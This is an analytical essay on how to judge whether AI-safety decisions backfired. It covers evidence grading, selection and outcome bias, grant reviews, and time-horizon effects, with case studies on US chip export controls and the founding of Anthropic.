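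Former employees often know the most about a lab's decisions but are the least free to discuss them. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees told the court that the company had forced departing staff to sign lifetime non-disparagement agreements. Where such agreements are in force, the silence of former staff is little evidence that they were satisfied. Former employees who hold shares in a company also risk losing money by criticising it, so their criticism deserves more weight than their praise. Those who left to join or start a competitor, as Anthropic's founders did, have the opposite incentive.

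Press reports of the trial are quick and useful but contain errors. Local News Matters dates Altman's dismissal to 2024, a year late. Fortune (2026) gives Musk's demand as $150 billion, while Local News Matters gives $134 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Murati recalled Musk "creating chaos" among executives. The article probably should have named Altman, since Musk left in 2018 and Murati's written complaint of chaos in 2022 was about Altman. Outsiders need the written transcript for Musk's testimony because the public audio feed that the court announced in *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026) began on 4 May, after he had finished.

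### A grading scheme

The grades below apply to a single claim, so different claims in one document can receive different grades.

| Grade | Support for the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The person wrote it at the time, about their own acts or views, with no eye to the later dispute | Musk's doubts in 2016 about the nonprofit |
| B | The person witnessed it and described it later under oath, with opposing lawyers able to ask questions | Sutskever on where his screenshots came from |
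| C | The person witnessed it, but nobody has questioned them, or they wrote at the time to persuade | Murati's texts to Altman |
| D | Somebody repeats what a witness told them, or does not explain how they know | Reuters' sources on why Altman hurried ChatGPT |
| E | The claim has passed through two or more people, or nobody can trace it | The memo's Y Combinator story |

A claim moves up one grade if making it harmed the speaker at the time, and down one if the speaker stood to gain from it. Toner's account of the board's reasons drops from B to C because she was defending her own vote. Accounts that come from the same informant count once, at the highest grade among them.

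The grade measures how well placed someone was to know something and how freely they reported it, not how much it matters to the question. Musk's 2016 email gets an A, but it would be about equally likely whether or not founding OpenAI made AI more dangerous, so its Bayes factor on that question is close to 1.

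## Why well-known cases of backfire are not a fair sample

Arguments about backfire in AI often cite the same few cases, such as the founding of OpenAI and the release of ChatGPT. People draw general lessons from these cases, such as that anyone worried about AI should stay away from the leading laboratories. Those lessons are only as reliable as the sample of cases behind them, which a *selection effect* can distort when people notice and retell some cases more than others.

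### From a decision to a famous story

A decision usually becomes a famous story only if something dramatic follows it, a well-known person made it, documents about it survive, and someone has a reason to tell it. OpenAI's founding meets all four conditions. ChatGPT was an immediate success, Musk and Altman were already well known, a lawsuit made their emails public, and Musk had a reason to tell the story because he was the one suing. A small charity that ran an AI safety summer school in 2016 meets none of these conditions, whatever its students went on to do.

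Let b be the share of decisions that backfire, s the chance that a backfire becomes a story, and r the chance that any other decision does. Then

share of backfires among stories = b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·r).

Suppose that 10% of decisions backfire, and that 60% of backfires become well known but only 5% of other decisions do. Out of 1,000 decisions, 100 backfire, and 60 of those become well known. Of the other 900, 45 do. Backfires therefore make up 60 of the 105 well-known cases, or 57%, although they are only 10% of all decisions.

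Only the ratio of s to r matters, and here it is 12. A small advantage at each of several filters can produce a ratio that large. If a decision that backfired is 1.86 times as likely as another decision to pass each of four independent filters, the combined ratio is 1.86⁴, or about 12.

Nobody knows how likely backfires are to become well-known stories compared with other decisions about AI, so nobody can work out the true rate of backfire from the stories. If 57% of the stories are backfires, the true rate would be 10% if backfires were 12 times as likely as other decisions to become stories, 31% if they were 3 times as likely, and 73% if they were half as likely.

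### Choosing cases by their outcome

Political scientists often study revolutions by picking countries that had one. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) showed how choosing cases this way can mislead. Many scholars had tried to explain rapid economic growth by studying Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled workers, so the scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow.

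Geddes scored labor repression in developing countries from 1 (free unions) to 4 (unions banned or controlled by the state, no strikes, or severe violence against workers). She compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Among seven East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across the developing world it accounted for 7%, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. Slow-growing countries repressed their workers just as often, but the scholars who linked repression to growth had not looked at them.

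Geddes also re-examined Theda Skocpol's theory of revolution, which rested mainly on France, Russia and China. Skocpol held that foreign military threats set off revolutions in countries with certain kinds of landowners and villages. Geddes found nine Latin American countries that fitted the description and looked for wars that ended in invasion or lost territory. Of eight such defeats, only Bolivia's in 1935 was followed by a revolution within 20 years. Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without a recent defeat. Geddes did not claim to have refuted Skocpol, because her own sample was not random and her measure of threat was crude.

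The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Critics may notice that the famous cases all involve people who feared AGI and then joined the effort to build it. That pattern can explain the backfires only if it is less common among the safety projects that did not backfire, and hardly anyone has counted those projects.

In business, the missing cases are mostly failures. Denrell's *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* starts from the fact that unsuccessful companies disappear, while books and the business press concentrate on successful ones. Suppose 100 companies each take a gamble that is equally likely to double their size or destroy them, and 100 cautious companies stay as they are. Both groups have the same average result. But an observer who studies only the survivors finds that every gambler doubled in size, and concludes that gambling makes companies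 grow. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004), the same thing happens with managers, because organisations promote those who do well and remove those who don't.

### When the ending changes the verdict

A dramatic ending also affects how people rate the decision before it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of 15 medical decisions, along with everything the decision-maker had known. In one, a physician decides to operate on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 higher when the outcome was good.

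Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count in rating a decision. Seven said no, and the eighth was unsure. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had given higher ratings to the decisions that turned out well.

In a later experiment, 111 students imagined a partner who chose decks of cards for both of them, with red cards winning money. In one version, the partner drew first from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black cards, then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching makes sense after a black card, because it suggests that the unknown deck is poor, but not after a red one. Yet the students became more willing to let the partner choose for them after two wins, when the switch had been a mistake, and less willing after two losses, when it had been sensible. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated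 the 1988 medical experiment with 692 people online and again found that outcomes changed their ratings.

This *outcome bias* differs from hindsight bias, which makes a result seem more predictable than it was. Baron and Hershey told the students the probabilities, and the outcome still affected their ratings. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome can be fair evidence against a decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Outsiders know little about why OpenAI's leaders chose some release dates, so a bad result gives some reason to suspect carelessness. There is less reason to suspect it when decision-makers published their thinking beforehand.

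### One grant and the ten beside it

Open Philanthropy (2017) did publish its reasons for giving OpenAI $30 million over three years, a grant that critics of the AI safety movement often cite. In return, Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk.

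OpenAI was already more than a year old when it received the grant, so the grant cannot have caused its founding. It may have changed how soon OpenAI needed other investors, who sat on its board, and how people worried about AI saw it. If OpenAI had closed in 2019, the same grant, made for the same reasons, would get little attention. The published account also gave critics something to cite, because it disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI and advised the funder, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister.

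One criticism came too early for outcome bias to explain it. In April 2017, Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the money was too small to matter much to OpenAI, then what OpenAI gained was the funder's endorsement. He counted the grant as larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. A list that riceissa (2017) posted that August supports him:

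| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | Future of Life Institute, for a research competition | $1,186,000 |
| June 2016 | George Mason University | $264,525 |
| August 2016 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $500,000 |
| August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, at Berkeley | $5,555,550 |
| November 2016 | Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group | $199,000 |
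| December 2016 | AI Impacts, a research project | $32,000 |
| March 2017 | Future of Humanity Institute, at Oxford | $1,994,000 |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 |
| March 2017 | Distill, a machine learning journal | $25,000 |
| May 2017 | UCLA School of Law | $1,536,222 |
| July 2017 | Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | $2,400,000 |

OpenAI received one of this funder's eleven AI grants, but that grant made up 69% of the money. A firm verdict on it would show only what happened with the largest and most unusual of the eleven. To know whether the funder's AI grants tended to backfire, we also have to examine the other ten, which almost nobody discusses.

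### Backfires that nobody retells

The filters can also hide backfires. Suppose a grant to a university laboratory mostly helps train people who later make AI more capable. The harm would come years later and be spread over dozens of careers, so no single event would prompt anyone to trace it back to the grant.

Suppose that, besides the 10% of decisions in the earlier calculation that backfire visibly, another 10% backfire slowly, and only 2% of those become stories. In 1,000 decisions, 60 of the 100 visible backfires and 2 of the 100 slow ones become stories. A person who learns from stories then hears of 30 visible backfires for every slow one, even though the two kinds are equally common.

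Other cases stay hidden because they are embarrassing. The people who know most about a failed project are usually those who ran it and those who funded it. OpenAI's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's page about their grant before it was published, and Open Philanthropy also let the recipients review *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) and *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. This helps to catch mistakes, but it also makes a blunt verdict less likely. In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Karnofsky reported that Open Philanthropy had finished an internal review of its AI grants' impact and the lessons learned, but said only that it might publish a summary.

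### Judging a complete set

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) is a rare attempt to judge whole rounds of grants. Effective altruists set up the Long-Term Future Fund to support work on the long-term future, including AI safety. The fund listed its grants and explained them when it made them, as in *April 2019* (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). Sempere searched online for what each recipient in the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds had done since.

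| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a possible conflict of interest. Of the 23 he counted, between 11 (48%) and 17 (74%) met expectations, depending on how many of the six grants with little information succeeded. He at first took a lack of information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of these grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. He kept the grant-by-grant verdicts private, partly because a wrong one could hurt somebody who had taken a reasonable risk.

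The review compares each grant with what people hoped for, which doesn't test for backfire. One success was Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and whose average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000 for the nine videos he made after the grant. Sempere notes that the value depends on whether the videos produce researchers or donors, or change society more broadly, which he could not measure. A successful project that also drew people into building more powerful AI would still count as a success, so these counts can't be used to estimate a backfire rate.

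More recent accounts by funders tend to emphasise successes. Manifund, which gives selected people money to pass on to AI safety projects, argued in 2026 that a few successes are enough to show that its programme is worthwhile, because giving is "hits-based". Its example is $143,000 that helped start the research group Timaeus in 2023. Timaeus later merged with another organisation and received a $160 million grant. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) mentions a training programme which reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The programme admits only 4% to 7% of applicants, so many alumni might have found such work anyway.

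Manifund's reasoning works if the worst a grant can do is waste its money, because one great success can make up for many failures. But a grant that backfires can do far more harm than wasting its money, so a few successes cannot show that a programme did good overall.

*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* takes a more promising approach by asking in advance, for many AI safety projects, whether a named outsider will take a costly and publicly recorded action that relies on the project's new work by the end of 2028. For a campaign group, that could be a member of parliament signing its statement. The paper acknowledges that this question suits community projects and awareness campaigns poorly. The question also doesn't measure harm, so a project could still count if a company relied on its safety tool to release a dangerous model sooner.

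### Fixing the list first

A fairer study would settle which decisions to examine before anyone looked at how they turned out:

1. Choose a type of decision and a period, such as all grants on AI risk that one funder made between 2015 and 2017.
2. Take the list from records that don't depend on fame, such as a grants database. Include rejected applications if possible, because they give some idea of what happens without the money.
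3. If there are too many decisions to examine, choose among them at random.
4. Write down which harm to measure, up to what date, and what evidence would show that the decision made a difference.
5. Have one group judge whether each decision was wise, using only what people knew at the time, with names and results removed. Have another group judge what the decision caused.
6. Report every verdict, including "cannot tell", and give the highest and lowest totals that the unknown cases allow.

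How cases are chosen has a large effect on the answer. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) simulated comparative case studies and found that some rules for choosing cases were much more reliable than others. Blinding judges would only partly work, because they would recognise a $30 million grant to a new AI laboratory at once, but probably not a $32,000 grant to a small research project.

### When one disaster outweighs the rest

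The main objection to sampling is that a rare disaster may outweigh many typical decisions. Suppose 99 grants each prevent one unit of harm and the hundredth causes 500. The typical grant does good, but the 100 grants together leave the world 401 units worse off. Even a complete review of a small programme could miss such a disaster, because if one grant in a hundred is disastrous, a set of 23 has a 79% chance of containing none. On this view, people are right to pay most attention to the famous disasters.

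The objection is correct that a backfire rate is not enough, but it doesn't justify choosing cases by their fame. A funder can usually tell beforehand which decisions carry the highest stakes. A review could examine all of those, whether or not they ended badly, plus a random sample of the rest, with each sampled decision weighted by the number it represents. In Open Philanthropy's list, the six grants above $1 million account for 98% of the money. Grant size is an imperfect guide to possible harm, since a cheap paper can spread a dangerous idea, but it doesn't depend on the outcome. The review should include large grants that went well, because reviewers need them for comparison to learn what distinguishes the ones that backfired.

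### What this means for studying a single case

Selection does not weaken good evidence about a particular decision. A message from Altman explaining why he hurried ChatGPT would be equally good evidence of his reasons if ChatGPT were unknown. Geddes also thinks studies of cases chosen by their outcome are ideal for finding out how something happened and suggesting causes, though they can't be used to test the resulting theories.

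In the invented example, the right starting probability is 57% for a decision picked at random from the famous stories and 10% for a funder considering a new grant. The 57% assumes that people retell decisions because they backfired. If they instead retell any decision that came before a disaster, whether or not it contributed, then fame is no evidence of backfire beyond the disaster itself, and an investigator who has already allowed for the disaster should not adjust again for the decision's fame.

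*Insights and Pitfalls* argues that case-study researchers should worry about selection even if they don't care whether their findings apply elsewhere. One reason is that the most extreme outcomes tend to occur when several things go wrong together. An investigator who studies only such a case will find many contributing causes and may overestimate how much each one usually matters.

An easy safeguard is to trace a less famous decision of the same type, using the same questions. For the OpenAI grant, the obvious comparison is the $5.6 million that Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley seven months earlier. Critics say the OpenAI grant encouraged people worried about AI to work on more capable systems. If the Berkeley center's students took such jobs just as often, Open Philanthropy's endorsement of OpenAI probably mattered less than the critics suppose.

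## How the date of the verdict can reverse it

Even with a fair sample of decisions, a verdict can depend on its *horizon*, the period it covers from the decision to a closing date. Moving the closing date can reverse the verdict because some effects arrive faster than others. A new chatbot can push rivals to hurry within weeks, while governments may take years to pass a law in response.

### Three months now, six months later

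Suppose a laboratory publishes a training method that makes AI models easier to control and also easier to sell. The extra sales bring transformative AI forward, which costs three months of preparation time at once. The method also has a probability p of letting governments hold back a dangerous model later, which would buy six months. The expected gain, in months, is

6p − 3,

which is positive if p is greater than one half. If p is 60%, publishing gains 0.6 months on average.

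With p at 60%, the decision has an expected gain of 0.6 months, but no reviewer will ever observe that result. A reviewer who stops counting after a year finds a loss of three months, whatever p was. One who waits until governments have acted or failed to act finds either a gain or a loss of three months. The decision was a good bet, but it had a 40% chance of ending in a loss.

The break-even point depends on two further assumptions. If a month of preparation is worth twice as much close to transformative AI as it is now, p only has to exceed 25%. But if there is a one-in-four chance that transformative AI arrives before governments can act, and all months count equally, p has to exceed two thirds.

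A verdict can also change for reasons unrelated to the horizon. A reviewer in 2026 may have learned something new about what happened in 2022, or may be judging a later action by the same people instead of the original decision. Neither case is a sign reversal, which comes only from counting more effects of the same decision.

### Job training

Economists have found that the measured effects of programmes for unemployed people can change sign over time. They compare participants with similar people who did not take part, often for several years. IZA World of Labor's *How to minimize lock-in effects of programs for unemployed workers* explains that participants tend to do worse at first because they spend less time looking for work, which economists call the *lock-in effect*.

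Card, Kluve and Weber (2015), in *What Works?*, pooled 857 estimates from 207 studies of employment programmes. On average, training raised participants' employment rate by 2.0 percentage points in the first year after the programme, 6.6 points in the second and 6.7 points after that. Across all types of programme, 22 had a statistically significant harmful effect in the first year and were measured again after more than two years. By then about seven were significantly beneficial, twelve had no clear effect and three were still harmful.

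Lechner, Miquel and Wunsch (2005), in *Long-Run Effects of Public Sector Sponsored Training in West Germany*, followed people who began training in 1993 and 1994. Short courses lasted up to six months, and retraining for a new occupation typically took two years. The table gives the effect on participants' employment rate, in percentage points, compared with taking no programme.

| Months after the start | Short courses | Retraining |
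|---|---|---|
| 24 | +17.6 | −8.2 |
| 84 | +7.9 | +15.7 |

An official who judged the programmes after two years would have kept the short courses and cancelled the retraining. After seven years, retraining looked better. But these figures only measure how many people had jobs in a particular month. Retrained people's total earnings since the start did not catch up until month 69, compared with month 8 for the short courses, and their total time in work was not significantly ahead even after eight years. So a programme can look good at a given date but doubtful over the whole period up to then. A review of an AI decision also has to choose whether to judge the situation at the closing date or the whole period, because a good safety law in force in 2030 would not cancel the harm done by a race in the years before it.

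IZA World of Labor's *The dynamics of training programs for the unemployed* warns that reviewers who ignore how effects develop can judge training too harshly. But poor early results don't always improve, and some programmes' effects never change sign. The OECD found that training in Slovenia raised employment by 10 percentage points after a year and by about 9 after 30 months. In the randomised trials that Card and colleagues collected, the average effect shrank from 4.4 points to 0.5, although many of those trials tested job-search help, which teaches few lasting skills.

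The set of cases can also change with the horizon. The average effect of subsidies to private employers rises from 1.1 points to 21.1 over time, but probably because the estimates at different horizons come from different studies. Card and colleagues found no such rise when they followed the same programmes throughout. Anyone who defends an AI decision by appealing to later benefits therefore needs to explain how those benefits will come about, as economists can for training.

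### Verdicts on the chip export controls

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. According to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, the aims were to hold back Chinese AI and supercomputing and to stop China from producing its own advanced chips or the machines that make them. Judged by those aims, the controls backfired if they left China's AI and chip industries stronger than they would otherwise have been. Whether a weaker Chinese AI industry makes the world safer is a separate question.

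Before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the controls seemed to be failing on chips. In September 2023 Huawei launched a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Smaller numbers mean more advanced chips, and the rules were supposed to stop China at 14 to 16 nanometres. CSIS concluded that the gap between China and the world's best chipmakers had shrunk. On AI models, though, the controls seemed to be working. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been the company's problem, and that the problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips".

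Six months after R1, the two verdicts had changed places. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argued that restrictions on equipment had badly slowed Chinese chipmaking, but that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models. The US commerce secretary had testified that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, whereas China had reportedly imported about a million weakened Nvidia chips legally in 2024. Chinese models scored nearly as well as American ones on standard tests. The controls might still have made it harder to serve many users, since DeepSeek had to limit access after R1 came out. But media reports suggested that up to 80% of China's AI chips were idle, so a chip shortage may not have been the main obstacle.

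By late 2026 people knew more about why Chinese models had kept up. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had reached China anyway. Part of the evidence is that China records server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan records sending. Some of that gap is expected, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them. But the high prices of servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia suggest that many contained AI chips. Chinese companies also rented chips in foreign data centres, which supplied roughly 30% of their AI computing power, according to an estimate quoted in *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026).

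Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, adds a third source of help, *distillation*, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If Chinese laboratories relied on all three, R1 was weaker evidence against the controls than it seemed, because DeepSeek built it under rules that left many ways around them, and perhaps with help from American models. The distillation claim is new evidence about old effects, so it revises the 2025 verdict but is not a sign reversal.

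On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that data centres abroad would need a licence to sell significant computing power to Chinese clients. Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China" (ABC News, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, 2026). Kok and colleagues report that SMIC was running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest Chinese chips. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, Tao (2026) recounts a CNBC report, carried by the Chinese newspaper Global Times, that the new limits and efforts to stop distillation could together widen the gap between American and Chinese models through 2027.

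| When the verdict was given | Chinese chipmaking | Chinese AI models | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before R1 | The controls seem to be failing | The controls seem to be working | Huawei's phone; Liang's complaint about chips |
| Mid-2025 | The controls seem to be working | The controls seem to make little difference | Huawei's low output; R1 and test scores |
| Late 2026 | Output is growing but cannot meet demand | The controls seem to be working again | Smuggling data; waiting lists; Tencent's warning |

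The latest shortages come largely from the 2026 rule. Crediting them to the October 2022 decision requires arguing that officials could not have written the later rule without the earlier ones. That is plausible, since the later rule was meant to close a gap in the earlier ones. But the later rule was also a choice, and if the government had chosen differently in November 2026, the 2022 decision would have a worse record.

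### What was already under way

Both sides credit the October 2022 controls with effects that began earlier. AI Frontiers argues that SMIC might have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips if it had been able to buy extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. SMIC would have received its first in 2019. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block these sales, so that benefit, probably the largest anyone claims, came from an earlier decision.

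The backfire argument has the same weakness. SMIC made Huawei's 7-nanometre processor with older machines by breaking each pattern into several simpler exposures. The Taiwanese company TSMC had already used this method for its early 7-nanometre chips, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. In July 2022, three months before the controls, the analysis firm TechInsights reported finding a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine. The controls therefore did not provoke SMIC into finding the method, although they failed to stop SMIC from using it.

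China's drive for self-sufficiency also predates the controls. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese capacity for less advanced chips grew four times faster than world demand from 2014 to 2025. It also cites a projection that Chinese companies will supply 50% of China's AI chips in 2026. That share is poor evidence that the controls made Chinese chipmakers stronger. If a country makes 45 of every 100 chips it uses and its imports fall from 55 to 45, its share rises to 50% even though it makes no more chips than before.

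CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points to solar panels and electric cars, two industries that the United States did not restrict. Tesla built up a Chinese supply chain that now serves its competitors, and most of its early Chinese employees reportedly left for rival Chinese firms. Selling to China did not keep it dependent in these industries, which weakens the claim that China would have stayed dependent on Nvidia if Washington had allowed the sales. The comparison is loose, because chipmaking depends on machines that only a few foreign companies can build.

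The Cipher Brief, a security news site, gives the opposing view that the controls bought time but also created a separate Chinese AI industry free of Western influence. An Asia Society article replies that this account overstates how fast and how well Chinese firms are replacing foreign chips. The Hudson Institute, which favours the controls, estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's.

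Kok and colleagues describe firms that had treated Chinese chips as a back-up plan and made them a priority only after the new rules of November 2026. If this is right, the October 2022 controls pushed companies toward Chinese chips much less than the backfire argument needs. Beijing itself may still have pushed them hard. It withheld approval for a shipment of about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips even though Washington had licensed some sales.

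### The controls in 2030

The argument about backfire is increasingly about dates that have not arrived. In May 2026 the Internet Governance Project (2026) observed that the debate had moved from whether controls could contain China to how long they could delay it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, forecasts how many times more AI computing power the United States will have than Chinese firms. Under strict enforcement the ratio doubles from 6 to 12 in 2027. Under a looser deal that lets Chinese firms rent American chips through US cloud companies, it peaks at 7 that year. The forecasts for 2030 depend on how many chips China makes:

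| US policy | Ratio if Chinese output grows slowly | Ratio if Chinese output grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser deal | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement gives the larger American lead in each column. But the backfire argument is that strictness itself makes Chinese output grow quickly. If it does, and output would otherwise have grown slowly, the right comparison is between strict enforcement with fast growth and a looser deal with slow growth. The ratio is 5 in both, so on these forecasts, even under the strongest version of the argument, the American lead in 2030 is the same with either policy. For strict enforcement to backfire, the harm would have to come after 2030, or Chinese output would have to grow faster than in Rhodium's optimistic case. The forecasts measure computing power, which is only one influence on how good a country's AI is.

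How much the effects of the chip controls after 2030 matter depends on when the most powerful AI arrives. When the Trump administration loosened the controls, the former national security adviser Jake Sullivan called the decision "nuts". Brookings, a Washington research institute, replied that the decision might be right if superintelligence is not imminent. Sullivan had written, with Tal Feldman, that many choices about chip controls depend on whether one believes it is. A large lead in 2027 could be decisive if superintelligence arrives in 2028, but a strong Chinese chip industry in the 2030s could matter much more if it takes until 2045. Two people who agree about every effect of the controls could therefore disagree about whether they backfired, because they expect superintelligence at different times.

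### Anthropic in 2021, 2023 and 2026

At the end of 2021 Anthropic had no product, so anyone judging its founding had to rely largely on its founders' intentions. The immediate effects were that OpenAI lost several people who worried about safety and the field gained a competitor. In 2022 Anthropic trained its first Claude model and held back its release, which counted in its favour.

By 2023 Claude was on sale, and a critic estimated that Anthropic had brought transformative AI forward by three to five months. In that debate, Karnofsky was less worried about a careful lab speeding up AI than he had been in mid-2022, before ChatGPT. He thought the downsides had kept shrinking, though he remained ambivalent. His marriage to an Anthropic co-founder is a reason to treat his view with caution, but he also admitted doubts about the plan she had followed.

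Karnofsky was comparing what a careful lab would add at two different dates, so his statement isn't a sign reversal in Anthropic's favour. If such a lab does less harm in 2023 than in 2022, that doesn't cancel harm Anthropic had already done in 2022. The evidence about that year has since become less favourable to Anthropic. In 2026, Reuters reported that rumours about Claude had hurried the release of ChatGPT, which supports the worry Karnofsky had in mid-2022.

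In 2026 Anthropic became a leading advocate of slowing AI down. According to Rhodium Group, its position is that AI that builds its own successors may soon be powerful and dangerous enough to justify speed limits, but that the United States can slow down only if China does too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that Altman, Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown.

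On the favourable reading, this is the benefit the founders were waiting for. Politicians and rival companies listen to Amodei because his company builds some of the best models, and they would have paid less attention to a professor making the same proposal. On the unfavourable reading, Anthropic is asking for protection from a race it helped speed up, and its demand that China be slowed first could make that race more hostile. Because of that demand, Anthropic would also share the blame if tighter export controls backfired, so the verdict on the company is tied to the verdict on the controls.

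If Anthropic caused a loss of three to five months, as the critic estimated, then by the earlier formula a slowdown that gained six months would need a 50% to 83% chance of happening to break even. One wait of 60 to 90 days would recover only two or three months, but several could make up the loss, and late months may be worth more than early ones. If the critic's estimate is too high, as the evidence about ChatGPT suggests, even one wait might be enough.

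The slowdown also has to depend on Anthropic. Had Amodei stayed at OpenAI, he might have made the same proposal from there, to a similar audience. If so, Anthropic's founding led to the call for a slowdown, but the call would have happened without it. A defender would have a stronger case if a rival executive or a legislator had changed position because of something only Anthropic could offer, such as its willingness to accept limits on its own models.

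### Cluelessness

Verdicts about short-term effects are easier to check. Reviewers can use documents to find out whether Anthropic hastened ChatGPT's release, but not yet whether it made transformative AI safer, which is what its founders cared about. What-if judgements also tend to become less accurate the further they reach past the decision. A reviewer therefore has to choose between answering a minor question with good evidence and answering the important one with weak evidence.

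In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about distant effects. Helping a stranger across a road may delay a driver and so change which children are born, with consequences that last for centuries. But we have no more reason to expect those consequences to be good than bad, so they cancel out when we decide what to do. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness* and thinks it is harmless.

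*Complex cluelessness* is more serious. It arises when we have definite reasons to expect large distant effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is donating to a charity that saves lives in poor countries. The gift may also change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad. Founding Anthropic seems to be the same kind of case, because there are specific reasons to think both that it sped up the race and that it made a slowdown more likely.

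One way to represent complex cluelessness is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. In the example with an expected gain of 6p − 3, suppose the evidence only shows that p is between 30% and 70%. The expected gain is then between −1.2 and +1.2 months, so its sign is undetermined. If p is between 55% and 80%, the expected gain is between 0.3 and 1.8 months, so it is positive. We can therefore sometimes reach a verdict on a distant effect without knowing its exact size.

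A sceptic can object that founders have to choose anyway, so they might as well act on a best guess. This is a fair defence of the founders in 2021, who could not wait for better evidence. It gives a historian much less reason to announce a verdict, because the historian can say that we don't know whether the overall effect was good or bad. If we can't tell whether founding Anthropic backfired, neither its critics nor its defenders can rely on its long-run effects.

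### Fixing the dates in advance

Reviewers can judge more honestly by choosing closing dates before they look at the results, reporting whether the decision had helped or backfired by each date, and naming an event that would change their verdict. Many verdicts on the export controls followed a surprise, such as Huawei's phone or DeepSeek's R1, but it is better to base closing dates on how long the expected effects should take. A rival can train a new model in about three months, but a country may need many years to build a chip industry.

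For the founding of Anthropic, such a report might look like this at the end of 2026:

| Closing date | Sign on present evidence | Event that would change or settle it |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | Probably negative, by a small amount | Discovery of an OpenAI plan, older than the rumours about Claude, to release ChatGPT that November |
| End of 2026 | Unclear | Evidence of what rivals' schedules and safety work would have been without Anthropic |
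| End of 2028 | Unknown | A binding delay that rivals obey and would not have accepted without Anthropic |
| Five years after transformative AI | Unknown | A disaster that Anthropic's models caused, or one that its safety methods prevented |

Critics and defenders of Anthropic's founding could fill in the table differently, but they would have to do it before 2028. A critic who would not count a binding delay in Anthropic's favour should say so now, and so should a defender who would still call the founding a success if no delay ever came.
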